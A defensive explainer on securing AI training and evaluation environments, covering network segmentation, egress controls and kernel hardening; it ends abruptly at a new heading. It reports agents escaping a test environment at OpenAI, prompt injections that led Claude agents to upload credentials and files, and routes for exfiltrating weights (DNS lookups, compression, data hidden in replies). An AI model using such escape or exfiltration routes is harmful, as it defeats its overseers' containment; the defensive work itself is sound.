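# Layered Security for AI Development and Evaluation Environments

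## What is an AI lab protecting, from whom, and why in layers?

Layered security means placing several safeguards between the valuable parts of a computer system and anyone who might steal, alter or disable them, so that if one safeguard fails, the others still protect those parts. Safety-critical industries have worked this way for decades. AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, apply the same approach to the machines on which they train, store and test those models.

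Much of that engineering already exists, because a training cluster is a kind of supercomputer. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes high-performance computing as fundamental infrastructure for training large AI models, so guidance for supercomputing centers also covers a good part of an AI lab. Labs differ most from supercomputing centers in their testing. An AI agent is a model that issues commands, reads the results and continues. To find out what an agent can do, a lab gives it working tools and sometimes turns off safeguards that customers' versions have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets,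 after OpenAI had missed or failed to act on warning signs.

### The zones and what each is worth

Supercomputing centers already have a standard security architecture. NIST published it in February 2024 in SP 800-223, a guide to high-performance computing security. Guo (2024), presenting the guide for NIST's working group, lists its four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. Guo explains that institutions work in silos and treat some of what they know as too sensitive to share, so a common architecture at least gives them a common vocabulary.

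An AI lab needs a finer division because it also writes its own software, serves models to customers and tests agents. The eight zones below are a simplification, and a real lab may well run training and evaluation on the same hardware.

| Zone | What it holds | What the lab stands to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff laptops | Browsers, messages, saved logins | Credentials for every other zone the employee can enter |
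| Code and build systems | Source code, training methods, the tools that turn code into running software | Trade secrets, and confidence in everything the lab builds |
| Data stores | Training data, user records, test questions with their answers | Private data, and training data free of tampering |
| Training cluster | Large numbers of AI processors, with unfinished models in memory | Computing time and partly trained weights |
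| Weight store | Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | The model itself: whoever copies the weights can run it |
| Inference servers | Weights in active use, customers' prompts and the replies | Weights, customer data and a working service |
| Evaluation sandboxes | Agents under test, with tools and sometimes with reduced safeguards | Valid test results, and the boundary around the agent |
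| Control plane | The systems that create, configure and stop workloads | Control over the boundaries of all the other zones |

The losses in the right-hand column are of different kinds. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguishes the unauthorized release of information from its unauthorized modification and from denying its use to authorized users. For weights, the main danger is release, which the lab may not notice because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. For build systems, modification is the worse danger, because one altered component ends up in every program the lab compiles afterwards. An attacker who shuts down the training cluster denies the lab its use and delays its work by weeks, without stealing anything.

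The control plane deserves particular care because an intruder there can reconfigure the other boundaries instead of breaking through them. The nearest equivalent in NIST's guide is the management zone. According to HPCwire (2023), the guide's 2023 draft lets only administrators with privileged authorization log into that zone, and they must log into the access zone first.

Valuable assets also move between zones as a model matures. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US policy research organization RAND, treats algorithms, data, human talent and computing power as the inputs to development and the weights as the output. Its table of controls includes network segmentation in all four phases of a system's life (design, development, deployment and operation). Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection appear only from deployment onward, although evaluation falls under development. Logging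 appears in every phase, so this gap may partly reflect how the table labels its controls. But a lab that tests capable agents needs someone monitoring them well before deployment.

### Three threats with different starting points

An outside attacker starts without access and must gain it, perhaps through a stolen password or a flaw in a public-facing server. Outsiders range from amateurs to intelligence services, and RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by which of these attackers it should stop. Concern about states is widespread among specialists. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage first. The ranking reflects their opinions and does not measure how often attacks occur. Several authors disclose a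 stake in companies that sell the kind of services the paper recommends, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether this had influenced the paper.

An insider is an employee, a contractor, or in practice anyone with an employee's login, and so starts with a valid account. For Saltzer and Schroeder, the biggest complication in securing a shared computer was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. A firewall at the edge of the network does not stop a researcher from copying weights that her job allows her to read.

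A lab gives its own AI agents a machine, tools and a task, so they don't need to steal a password or get hired to gain access. An agent may threaten the lab's security without any hostile aim. A model that training has rewarded for finishing tasks can finish one in a way nobody intended, possibly by exploiting the lab's own infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues treat such cases as a separate theme, and their experts ranked threat modeling for "AI self-attacks" fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Agents differ from human insiders in two ways that matter for designing defenses. A lab can run many copies of an agent at once, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which restrains most employees, can't be relied on to restrain a model.

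The threats also combine. An outsider who steals a login has an insider's access, and an outsider who plants instructions in a web page may steer an agent that reads it. So each boundary is safer if it is designed around what someone on the other side could do, rather than around a guess about who that will be.

### An example job, and what confines it

Suppose a lab wants to know how well a new agent can speed up slow numerical code. The agent gets shell tools, which let it run commands on a machine with a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI arithmetic. The agent's model runs on the inference servers, so the job has to reach a model API, which programs use to send prompts and receive output. The code also depends on Python packages, which are ready-made libraries that the job must download first.

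The job therefore needs two connections, one to a package source and one to the API. It doesn't need access to the weight store, other teams' results, the control plane or the open internet.

OpenAI's August 2026 incident report describes a real evaluation service much like this. The service gave each run its own container with a shell, Python, a browser and the means to install packages, and it controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Containers were supposed to fetch packages from internal mirrors instead of public registries. Some runs had no internet access by design, while others required limited browsing. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do.

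Several technologies can confine the job, and they all depend on the **kernel**, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and memory and keeps programs apart. Saltzer and Schroeder's explanation of the mechanism still holds. The processor keeps one bit that records whether the running program has privileges. An ordinary program runs with the bit off and cannot change the limits on its own memory. It can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to a supervisor program at an entry point fixed in advance. Today the kernel is the supervisor, and the request is a system call. A program makes one whenever it opens a file or a network connection. If the kernel mishandles even one type of system call, the program that made it may take control of the whole machine.

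A **container** is a set of processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network settings. Containers start fast and add little overhead because they all share the host's kernel. Sharing a kernel also means that a kernel flaw one container can trigger endangers the other containers on that host.

A **virtual machine** is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor divides a host's real hardware among its virtual machines. If the agent in the example takes over the kernel inside its virtual machine, the hypervisor still separates it from the host.

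**Sandbox** is the loosest of these terms because it names a purpose without specifying the technology. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as restricting what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. A container, a virtual machine or a combination could enforce such limits. The problem is old, and Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it under "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release that data.

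### Least privilege, defense in depth and zero trust

Security guidance uses these three terms so often together that they blur. They answer different questions.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. In the same paper, they also propose fail-safe defaults, which means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, and people complain quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through that nobody may notice. For the example job, the two principles together yield an allowlist with two entries.

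Defense in depth concerns what happens when a safeguard fails. NIST's glossary defines it as a strategy that integrates people, technology and operations to set up "variable barriers across multiple layers" of an organization. That definition omits a crucial condition. Software reliability researchers at City St George's, University of London, state outright that successive barriers should not fail from the same trigger or attack. OpenAI's report draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face break-in and calls for multiple, overlapping and independent controls for each security objective.

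Zero trust concerns why a system grants access and how often it makes that decision. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020; NIST SP 800-207) defines it as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Zero trust is meant to replace the older practice of checking people at the edge of a network and trusting them once inside. The paper compares that practice to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then share the boarding area with staff and crew, and everyone there is trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, which shrinks the trusted area.

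In NIST's model, a policy engine decides on each request, a policy administrator opens or closes the path, and an enforcement point in front of the resource carries out the decision. These components communicate over a control plane separate from the traffic they govern. Under the document's seven tenets, a location inside the company network earns no trust by itself, access lasts for one session and does not extend to other resources, and access decisions should consider the requesting device's current state. When the example job requests a package, then, the gateway checks which job is asking and whether that job may have the package, and it does not accept an address inside the cluster as proof of either.

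Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and expect most organizations to combine zero trust with perimeter defenses. NIST's later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, offers example builds that organizations can choose to adopt.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A lab could allow the example job exactly two connections and enforce both at a single gateway. This is least privilege without depth, because one bug in the gateway could defeat both limits. A lab could also put three firewalls in a row around a cluster in which every machine trusts every other, which gives depth against outsiders but no barrier to an agent already inside. Zero trust includes least privilege by definition, but it does not guarantee depth, since a system that sends every access decision through one policy engine depends heavily on that engine. Rose and colleagues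 list subversion of the decision process among the threats to zero trust architecture.

### The arithmetic of layers

A small calculation, using figures invented for illustration, shows why labs want layers and why the benefit is easy to overstate.

If three layers surround the example job, and each fails independently against 10 percent of attempts, the chance that one attempt defeats all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

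A shared cause might also defeat all three layers at once, say in 2 percent of attempts. It could be a kernel flaw, if all three run on the same kernel, or a stolen administrator's password that gives access to each layer's configuration. If the layers still fail independently in the other 98 percent of attempts, the total breach rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1 percent. That is 21 times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for about 95 percent of the breaches. A fourth independent layer of the same quality would reduce the total only to about 2.0 percent, while halving the frequency of the shared cause would reduce it to 1.1 percent. In this case, a lab with money for one improvement should look for what its layers have in common before buying another layer.

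*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) explains why failures are so rarely independent. Engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote two versions of a program, each failing once in a thousand demands, both would fail together only once in a million. In experiments, the failures were strongly correlated. The pairs were still much more reliable on average than single versions, so the second version was worth having, but it helped much less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

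Two defenses can be correlated even when they share no component, because the same attacks may be hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini express this for two intrusion detectors, A and B:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average rates at which the detectors miss attacks, θ_A and θ_B are their miss rates for each particular attack, and the covariance measures how much the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all attacks are quiet and half are noisy, and that each detector misses 19 percent of the quiet ones and 1 percent of the noisy ones. Each detector misses 10 percent on average, so multiplying the averages predicts that both will miss 1 percent of attacks, but the true figure is 1.81 percent. An attacker who learns of the weakness and sends only quiet attacks gets past both 3.61 percent of the time. If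 the lab replaces B with a detector that is strong on quiet attacks and weak on noisy ones, the joint miss rate falls to 0.19 percent for either type, which is lower than the 1 percent expected under independence. Littlewood and Strigini call this approach tailored diversity, meaning that each layer should be strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

Their analysis also shows that the value of a second barrier depends on the attack. For example, the internet has 13 root name servers, which direct traffic for the whole network. Guessing a separate password for each server takes an attacker 13 times as much work as guessing one, but exploiting a back door that all of them share takes hardly more work than exploiting it in one. If corrupting a single server is enough to mislead the rest, the extra servers give attackers more targets without adding any protection.

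Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. An automated agent can make 1,000 attempts far more easily than a burglar can.

Real attempts are not independent either, and assuming they are can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program that fails on a given input will fail on it again whenever the same conditions recur. Likewise, a thousand repetitions of an attack that the layers reliably stop add almost nothing to the chance of a breach. In the extreme case, 0.1 percent is the chance that a usable hole exists at all, and any attempt would find it. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then still 0.1 percent, but if the hole exists, all 1,000 succeed.

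The risk rises as an attacker learns from error messages, drops what failed and varies what nearly worked, so the five-hundredth attempt may have far better odds than the first. After the first success, intruders can use the same hole intensively until somebody closes it, so Littlewood and Strigini treat the time to the first successful intrusion as a separate quantity. In the example, a lab might run the evaluation 1,000 times with the same agent, machine image and package service. A flaw in any of these is present in every run, and if one run can leave a file where another can read it, the later run may not have to start from the beginning.

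## How does network segmentation limit what a workload can reach?

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and permits only specified connections between them. For the example job, the lab permits connections to the package source and the model API. It blocks all others, whether the agent attempts one on purpose, a downloaded package attempts one in the background or a researcher mistypes an address. RAND's baseline controls for the design phase include both segmentation and repositories of vetted packages.

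### One package request, control by control

Suppose the agent runs a command to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The job runs on Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, gives each pod its own network address, and runs the pods on machines called nodes.

Software on the node called the network plugin first checks the request against the NetworkPolicy, a set of rules about which connections a pod may open or accept. The rules can select other pods by label, whole namespaces (named groups of pods) or address ranges, and can specify ports. According to the official Kubernetes documentation, *Network Policies*, they cannot do anything that depends on TLS, the encryption on most web traffic. So a NetworkPolicy that lets the job download from the package mirror also lets it upload to the same server on the same port.

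A firewall between the evaluation subnet and the rest of the cluster checks the request next. A subnet is a block of addresses, and a lab can give each zone its own. The firewall's rule largely repeats the NetworkPolicy, but the repetition is useful because the two controls run on different machines. If an agent took over its node and switched off the plugin's rules there, the firewall would still block a connection to the weight store. Traffic that stays inside the subnet, such as one evaluation run contacting another, doesn't pass through the firewall, so the NetworkPolicy has to block it.

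The request then reaches a filtering proxy, a server that reads each request and forwards it if the rules permit. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, documents such a proxy for evaluations much like the example. By default, the proxy allows only three types of web request (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS) to hosts on its allowlist, with at most one byte of content attached. An agent can therefore copy a project from GitHub but cannot send changes back. The proxy also refuses to connect when an approved name leads to a private address, which prevents anyone from using a permitted name to reach an internal server. METR acknowledges that the rule restricts the type of request, but an agent can still send data out in the address of a page it requests.

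A NetworkPolicy can't redirect traffic through a proxy, but a lab can get much the same effect by making the proxy the only outside address the policy allows. A program that ignores the proxy then can't reach any other outside address.

The request finally reaches the gateway, which runs a zero-trust identity check. The example job's other connection, to the model API, depends on this check even more, because an API key can give access to a whole account. METR avoids this problem by having the runner, a trusted process outside the sandbox, make all the calls to the model. The sandbox holds neither a model key nor the gateway's address. The job still needs two connections, but the agent's shell needs only one.

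### Default-deny egress

Under default-deny egress, a workload cannot open an outbound connection until a rule permits it. Kubernetes, by default, lets a pod with no policy connect to anything. To change this, an administrator creates an egress policy that selects every pod in a namespace and lists no permitted destinations. Further policies can only add destinations, because Kubernetes permits whatever any of the policies allows, and the standard NetworkPolicy has no deny rules. A narrow policy for the example job therefore does not limit it to the listed destinations if a broader policy applies to the same pods.

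A policy also has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it. If the plugin doesn't support NetworkPolicy, Kubernetes accepts the rules but lets all traffic through. For example, minikube is a tool for running a small cluster on one computer, and its *Network Policy* documentation warns that the default installation does not support these policies. A researcher could develop an evaluation there and see it run without errors, but that would not show whether its isolation works.

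Even with a capable plugin, smaller gaps remain. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may start unprotected, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, the API offers no way to tell when processing has finished. The rules usually don't apply to pods that share their node's network address, because most plugins cannot separate their traffic from the node's own. The standard NetworkPolicy also doesn't log blocked connections. The easiest safeguard is probably to attempt a forbidden connection from inside each new sandbox and start the agent only if the attempt fails.

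Some plugins go beyond the standard. Cilium, which METR uses for its sandboxes, supports explicit deny rules, and METR uses one to block every sandbox from reaching internal infrastructure, whatever an individual task requests. Support for these extensions varies between providers. A demonstration from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, gives each team's sandboxes different egress rules. It runs on a self-managed copy of Cilium because Google's Autopilot clusters do not expose Cilium's own policies.

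Who can add an exception also matters. At METR's standard level, a task's own files control its network access, and one setting in them opens the whole internet. At the strict level, whoever launches the set of evaluations lists the permitted hosts, and METR's platform rejects any task that requires internet access if no hosts are listed. The strict level suits a lab that imports tasks from many authors, because nobody has to check every task file for a setting that allows internet access.

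An internal exercise at Anthropic suggests that default-deny egress can stop data theft that other safeguards miss. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post, describes how a researcher tricked an employee into giving a prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through egress controls that block the upload regardless of intent and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach.

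### What an allowlist entry grants

The same post argues for reading an allowlist as a list of what a workload can do through the permitted destinations. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine whose allowlist included Anthropic's own API, since the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed how to abuse that entry. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

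Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it makes every function at that destination available to whoever controls the agent. The company fixed the problem with a proxy that passes requests to the API only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers. Anthropic also reports that the hypervisor and the other established isolation tools held up, and that the failure was in the allowlist proxy it had built itself.

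For the example job, the entries "package source" and "model API" are too broad. The first should allow the job to download packages but not upload them. The second should allow it to send prompts to one model under its own identity, without access to file storage or other accounts. Even with these narrower entries, the agent could still send out anything it has read by including it in a prompt.

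### Paths that are easy to forget

A default-deny rule blocks DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, so the job can't find the package mirror by name until an administrator makes an exception. That exception can let data out, because DNS servers commonly forward queries they can't answer. If the cluster's server does this, an agent can look up a made-up name that ends in an attacker's domain, and the attacker's name server receives whatever text the agent put at the front. A name holds at most about 250 characters, so sending model weights this way would be far too slow, but a password fits easily in one name.

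METR's tighter configurations close this path by answering the sandbox's lookups with stand-in addresses and having a proxy outside the sandbox do the real lookups. Simpler setups rely on a DNS exception, which is easy to get wrong. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, warns that rules copied from generic Cilium examples fail on its clusters because a different component answers lookups there. An engineer whose job can no longer resolve hostnames may be tempted to allow DNS traffic to every destination. CoreWeave recommends starting in audit mode, in which Cilium logs violations but doesn't block them until the lab turns audit mode off.

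Cloud metadata addresses give a workload a more direct way to do serious damage. On Amazon's cloud, a program on a virtual machine can query 169.254.169.254 for information about that machine, which can include temporary credentials for the lab's cloud account. Rules that permit internet access by allowing every address may also allow this one. METR blocks it for all sandboxes, along with a second address that provides credentials to pods.

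Management networks also need to be isolated. Many servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software, even when the main system is off. An agent that reached this computer could replace the node's operating system, including its firewall rules, so these computers should be on a network that no workload can contact. NetworkPolicy provides limited protection because Kubernetes always permits traffic between a pod and its own node, so an agent may still be able to reach an administrative service that listens on the node.

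Traffic over GPU interconnects can bypass the host's firewall. Training spreads one model over many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and handling each transfer in the kernel would slow them down. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the network card copies data straight into another machine's memory without going through either machine's kernel. A host firewall filters packets in the kernel, so it never inspects these transfers. The network cards and switches have to enforce the separation instead, which they can do by dividing the fast network into partitions. If the example job needs only one GPU, the lab can avoid the issue by testing on a machine with no connection to the training cluster's fast network.

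### Transitive reach

The controls above determine whether one machine may contact another, but an agent can also reach other machines through the ones it is allowed to contact. **Transitive reach** is everything a workload can get to by following permitted connections from one service to the next.

Take five nodes: the sandbox, a package mirror, a model gateway, the inference servers and the internet. The lab permits four links, and each arrow points from the machine that may open a connection to the machine that accepts it:

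- sandbox → package mirror
- sandbox → model gateway
- package mirror → internet
- model gateway → inference servers

The sandbox can reach the internet through the mirror, which has internet access. A review of only the sandbox's own rules would conclude that it is offline, because it has no direct link to the internet. Removing one link at a time shows which link the path depends on.

| Link removed | What the sandbox can reach, directly or indirectly | Effect on the job |
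| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Mirror, internet, gateway, inference servers | Works |
| Sandbox → mirror | Gateway, inference servers | No packages |
| Mirror → internet | Mirror, gateway, inference servers | Works with the packages already stored |
| Sandbox → gateway | Mirror, internet | No model |
| Gateway → inference servers | Mirror, internet, gateway | No model |

Removing the link from the mirror to the internet is the only change that closes the path and keeps the job working. The mirror still needs new packages, which a separate import server can fetch, check and push to it. The import server has internet access, but neither the sandbox nor the mirror can open a connection to it, so adding it does not expand what the sandbox can reach, directly or through other machines.

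How useful a network path is to an agent depends on the service in the middle. A mirror that only serves stored files relays nothing. Many mirrors fetch missing packages on request, which sends the package name to the internet and gives the agent a narrow channel even if the software has no flaw. If the agent can take over the mirror through a bug, as in the package-service failure at OpenAI in July 2026, it gains whatever internet access the mirror has. A cautious lab draws the graph of network paths as if every service could be taken over, then decides which of the resulting paths it can tolerate.

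Data flows in both directions once a connection is open, which the arrows don't show. In METR's system, the runner reaches into the sandbox to run commands and read files. The sandbox cannot open a connection to the runner, but the runner processes output that an untrusted agent wrote. A flaw in that processing could put the agent's code on the runner, which has unrestricted internet access. METR treats the runner as trusted, so its code deserves as much scrutiny as the firewall's rules.

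According to the Kubernetes documentation, the NetworkPolicy system does not offer reachability tools. A lab has to assemble the reachability graph itself from sources including firewall rules, network policies, proxy settings and the configuration of each shared service, and update it whenever any of them changes.

### Outbound rate limits

Some connections have to stay open. Inference servers hold the weights and must send replies to users all day, so a lab cannot protect the weights there by refusing outbound traffic. It can limit how fast data leaves. The minimum time needed to copy something out is

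time = size / rate

Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 185 days at 1 megabit per second and about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. A limit on outbound bandwidth works because model weights are much larger than most of what a lab legitimately needs to send. It works even against an intruder who has defeated every other control, provided the intruder can't change the limit.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave, around the systems that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which it applied to Claude Opus 4. The announcement doesn't say what the limit is. Anthropic said it aimed to make the limit so low that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. In the accompanying report,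 Anthropic called the control experimental and said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The company also said that setting limits had brought an immediate benefit, because its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

Since then, researchers have examined how thieves might beat such limits. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an intruder who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to accounts that the intruder has created. They estimate the time in days as

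T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the intruder uses, and s is the share of each reply that can hide stolen data. The theft succeeds if nobody detects it during the T days it takes. If the daily chance of detection is fixed at p, the probability of success is (1 − p)^T.

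Compression weakens the limit by shrinking c. Companies can compress models only so far because the compressed models must still be cheap to run. A thief can compress much harder and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and lost only 1.6 percent in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They report 16-fold compression, but their figure of 1.15 bits per parameter is closer to 14-fold if the original used 16 bits. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not test whether the restored model works as well.

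A 16-fold reduction would cut the 185 days in the earlier example to less than 12. If the lab had a 5 percent chance of noticing the theft each day (a figure invented for illustration), the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from under 0.01 percent to about 55 percent. A lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful copy of the model. Nobody yet knows how small that is for the largest models.

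The rate limit has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the zone, because an attacker can use many channels in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, together they could send 10 gigabits per second and leak the whole 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no attack can remove more than 10 gigabytes of data.

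A busy service's normal replies may add up to the size of the model within a day, so a zone-wide cap low enough to prevent theft could also block legitimate traffic. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking the replies as well as measuring their total size. A model picks each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, so a separate, trusted server can rerun a request with the same seed and compare the outputs. Hidden data would show up as a deviation. Small differences in computer arithmetic also cause deviations, so the check has to tolerate a few, and a thief can hide data among them. In tests on a model of 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5 percent of the traffic could still carry stolen data. For a 1-terabyte model that a thief could otherwise copy in about a day, the check would extend the time to more than 200 days.

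The remaining leak grows with the size of the service. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) starts from a leak of about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to extract a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and the attacker controls all the output. The paper proposes making the computation exactly repeatable, so that the check no longer has to tolerate differences.

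Rate limits do almost nothing to stop the theft of small secrets. A 40-character access key is 320 bits and passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in a third of a millisecond. Algorithmic ideas, the techniques that make training cheaper or models better, are also compact. A 50-kilobyte memo explaining one would take 0.4 seconds. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that such ideas also leak through conversations and visible screens, which network controls cannot prevent. They recommend compartmentalization instead, so that fewer people and machines hold a complete idea. Segmentation contributes by keeping one team's code and documents out of another team's zone, though much of compartmentalization concerns people.

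### Weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for the highest of RAND's security levels, places the most sensitive weights in **weight enclaves**. These are isolated subnetworks that contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as training and inference systems. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so even an intruder who controls all the software inside can't raise it. The enclaves sit within a larger research network, which also has no connection to the outside world.

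The cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab needs other controls where they are not. They suggest keeping the outputs small, for example by removing a model's written reasoning from its replies before they leave the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside the enclave, which would write the full text. Text also compresses better than weights, so a cap on compressed traffic can be tighter than one on raw traffic.

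In this design, the example job would run outside the enclave, since the draft places experiments run by AI models in confined environments on the surrounding network. The agent would reach its model, which runs inside the enclave, through a narrow interface. The package mirror could not connect to the internet, because nothing on that network can, so new packages would have to come in through a controlled import.

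These rules make it much harder to train a model across several sites. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Sites that train a model together normally exchange gradients, the numbers used to update the model's weights. A full set has one number per weight, so at the same precision it is as large as the model. For the 2-terabyte model behind a 1-megabit-per-second limit, a single exchange would take 185 days, and a training run can need many thousands of exchanges. Compressing the gradients would help, but any limit loose enough for frequent exchanges would probably also let an attacker steal the weights.

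Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They offer one speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which couriers would carry the gradients between sites once a day. They also leave open whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough against state attackers, even with several encryption devices in series, and have not yet set the bandwidth thresholds. A lab now planning data centers has to choose between one very large site and several smaller ones before those questions are answered.

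## What does hardening the Linux kernel change?

Some of the example job's network rules, and the restrictions that separate its container from others, depend on the host machine's Linux kernel. Hardening means configuring the kernel to give programs fewer ways to attack it and to make its flaws harder to exploit.

### Why one flaw exposes every container

The kernel keeps a record of each process's owner, its privileges, and the files and networks it can access. A process in a container has a more restrictive record, but that record sits in the same kernel memory as all the others. If a memory bug in a system call lets the agent overwrite its own record, the agent can give itself the rights of root, the administrator account, and lift the restrictions on what it can access. It can then read the files and memory of every other container on the machine, including any API keys they hold.

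A very small error in the kernel can be enough to give an attacker root access. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes how XBOW, a company whose AI system searches for security flaws, gained root access with a 16-byte write. The flaw was in networking code for IBM mainframes. Few people had examined that code because it couldn't run on ordinary servers until a recent kernel change. Developers fixed the flaw in July 2026.

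The kernel's **attack surface** is the part of it that a program can reach and attack. Linux has more than 40 million lines of code, and much of it supports hardware or features that a given machine never uses. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes using AI agents to search the kernel for flaws. The agents first identified the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, which OpenAI counted as about 2.8 million lines, or 7 percent of the total.

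### Removing features

The surest way to neutralize a flaw in the kernel is to leave out the code that contains it. Much of the kernel comes in modules, which it often loads automatically when they are needed. A program that opens a connection with an obscure protocol can therefore cause the kernel to load that protocol's code, along with any flaws in it. An administrator can forbid particular modules. A stricter option is to let the machine load everything it needs at startup and then forbid all further loading until the next reboot. CGSecurity notes that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI recommends this stricter option.

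BPF lets software load small programs into the kernel. Cilium, the network plugin that METR uses, depends on it, and so do many monitoring tools. Those tools run with administrator privileges, and the agent's shell doesn't need BPF, so a lab can restrict BPF to administrators without affecting either.

io_uring is the best-documented case for removing a kernel feature. It lets a program submit many file and network operations to the kernel at once instead of making a system call for each. This is fast, but it weakens other defenses because filters on system calls don't apply to the individual operations in a batch. Google pays outside researchers who break into its test systems through the kernel. Google (2023) reports that 60 percent of the previous year's submissions exploited io_uring, and that the company paid about $1 million for them, out of $1.8 million since the program began. *Our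 learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) announced the findings to other security engineers.

The 60 percent partly reflects where researchers chose to look, since a new component with known weaknesses attracts people who want a reward. That choice less easily explains why every submission that got past Google's experimental defenses used io_uring. Google concluded that only trusted components could use it safely. According to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities*, the company disabled it in ChromeOS, blocked Android apps from using it and began working to turn it off by default in one of its Kubernetes services. The rules Google later published for kernelCTF, the program's successor, include a target with io_uring disabled. On one kernel version, the target also disables nftables, which filters network packets.

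Whether to allow user namespaces is a harder choice. They let an ordinary user act as root within a restricted view of the machine, which makes containers safer because their "root" has no special rights outside. But this limited root can also use kernel code otherwise reserved for administrators. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a July 2026 flaw in the code that schedules network traffic. Configuring that code requires network-administration rights, which an ordinary user can get inside a user namespace. A good compromise is to let the container software create user namespaces but stop programs inside the containers from doing so.

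### Restricting requests

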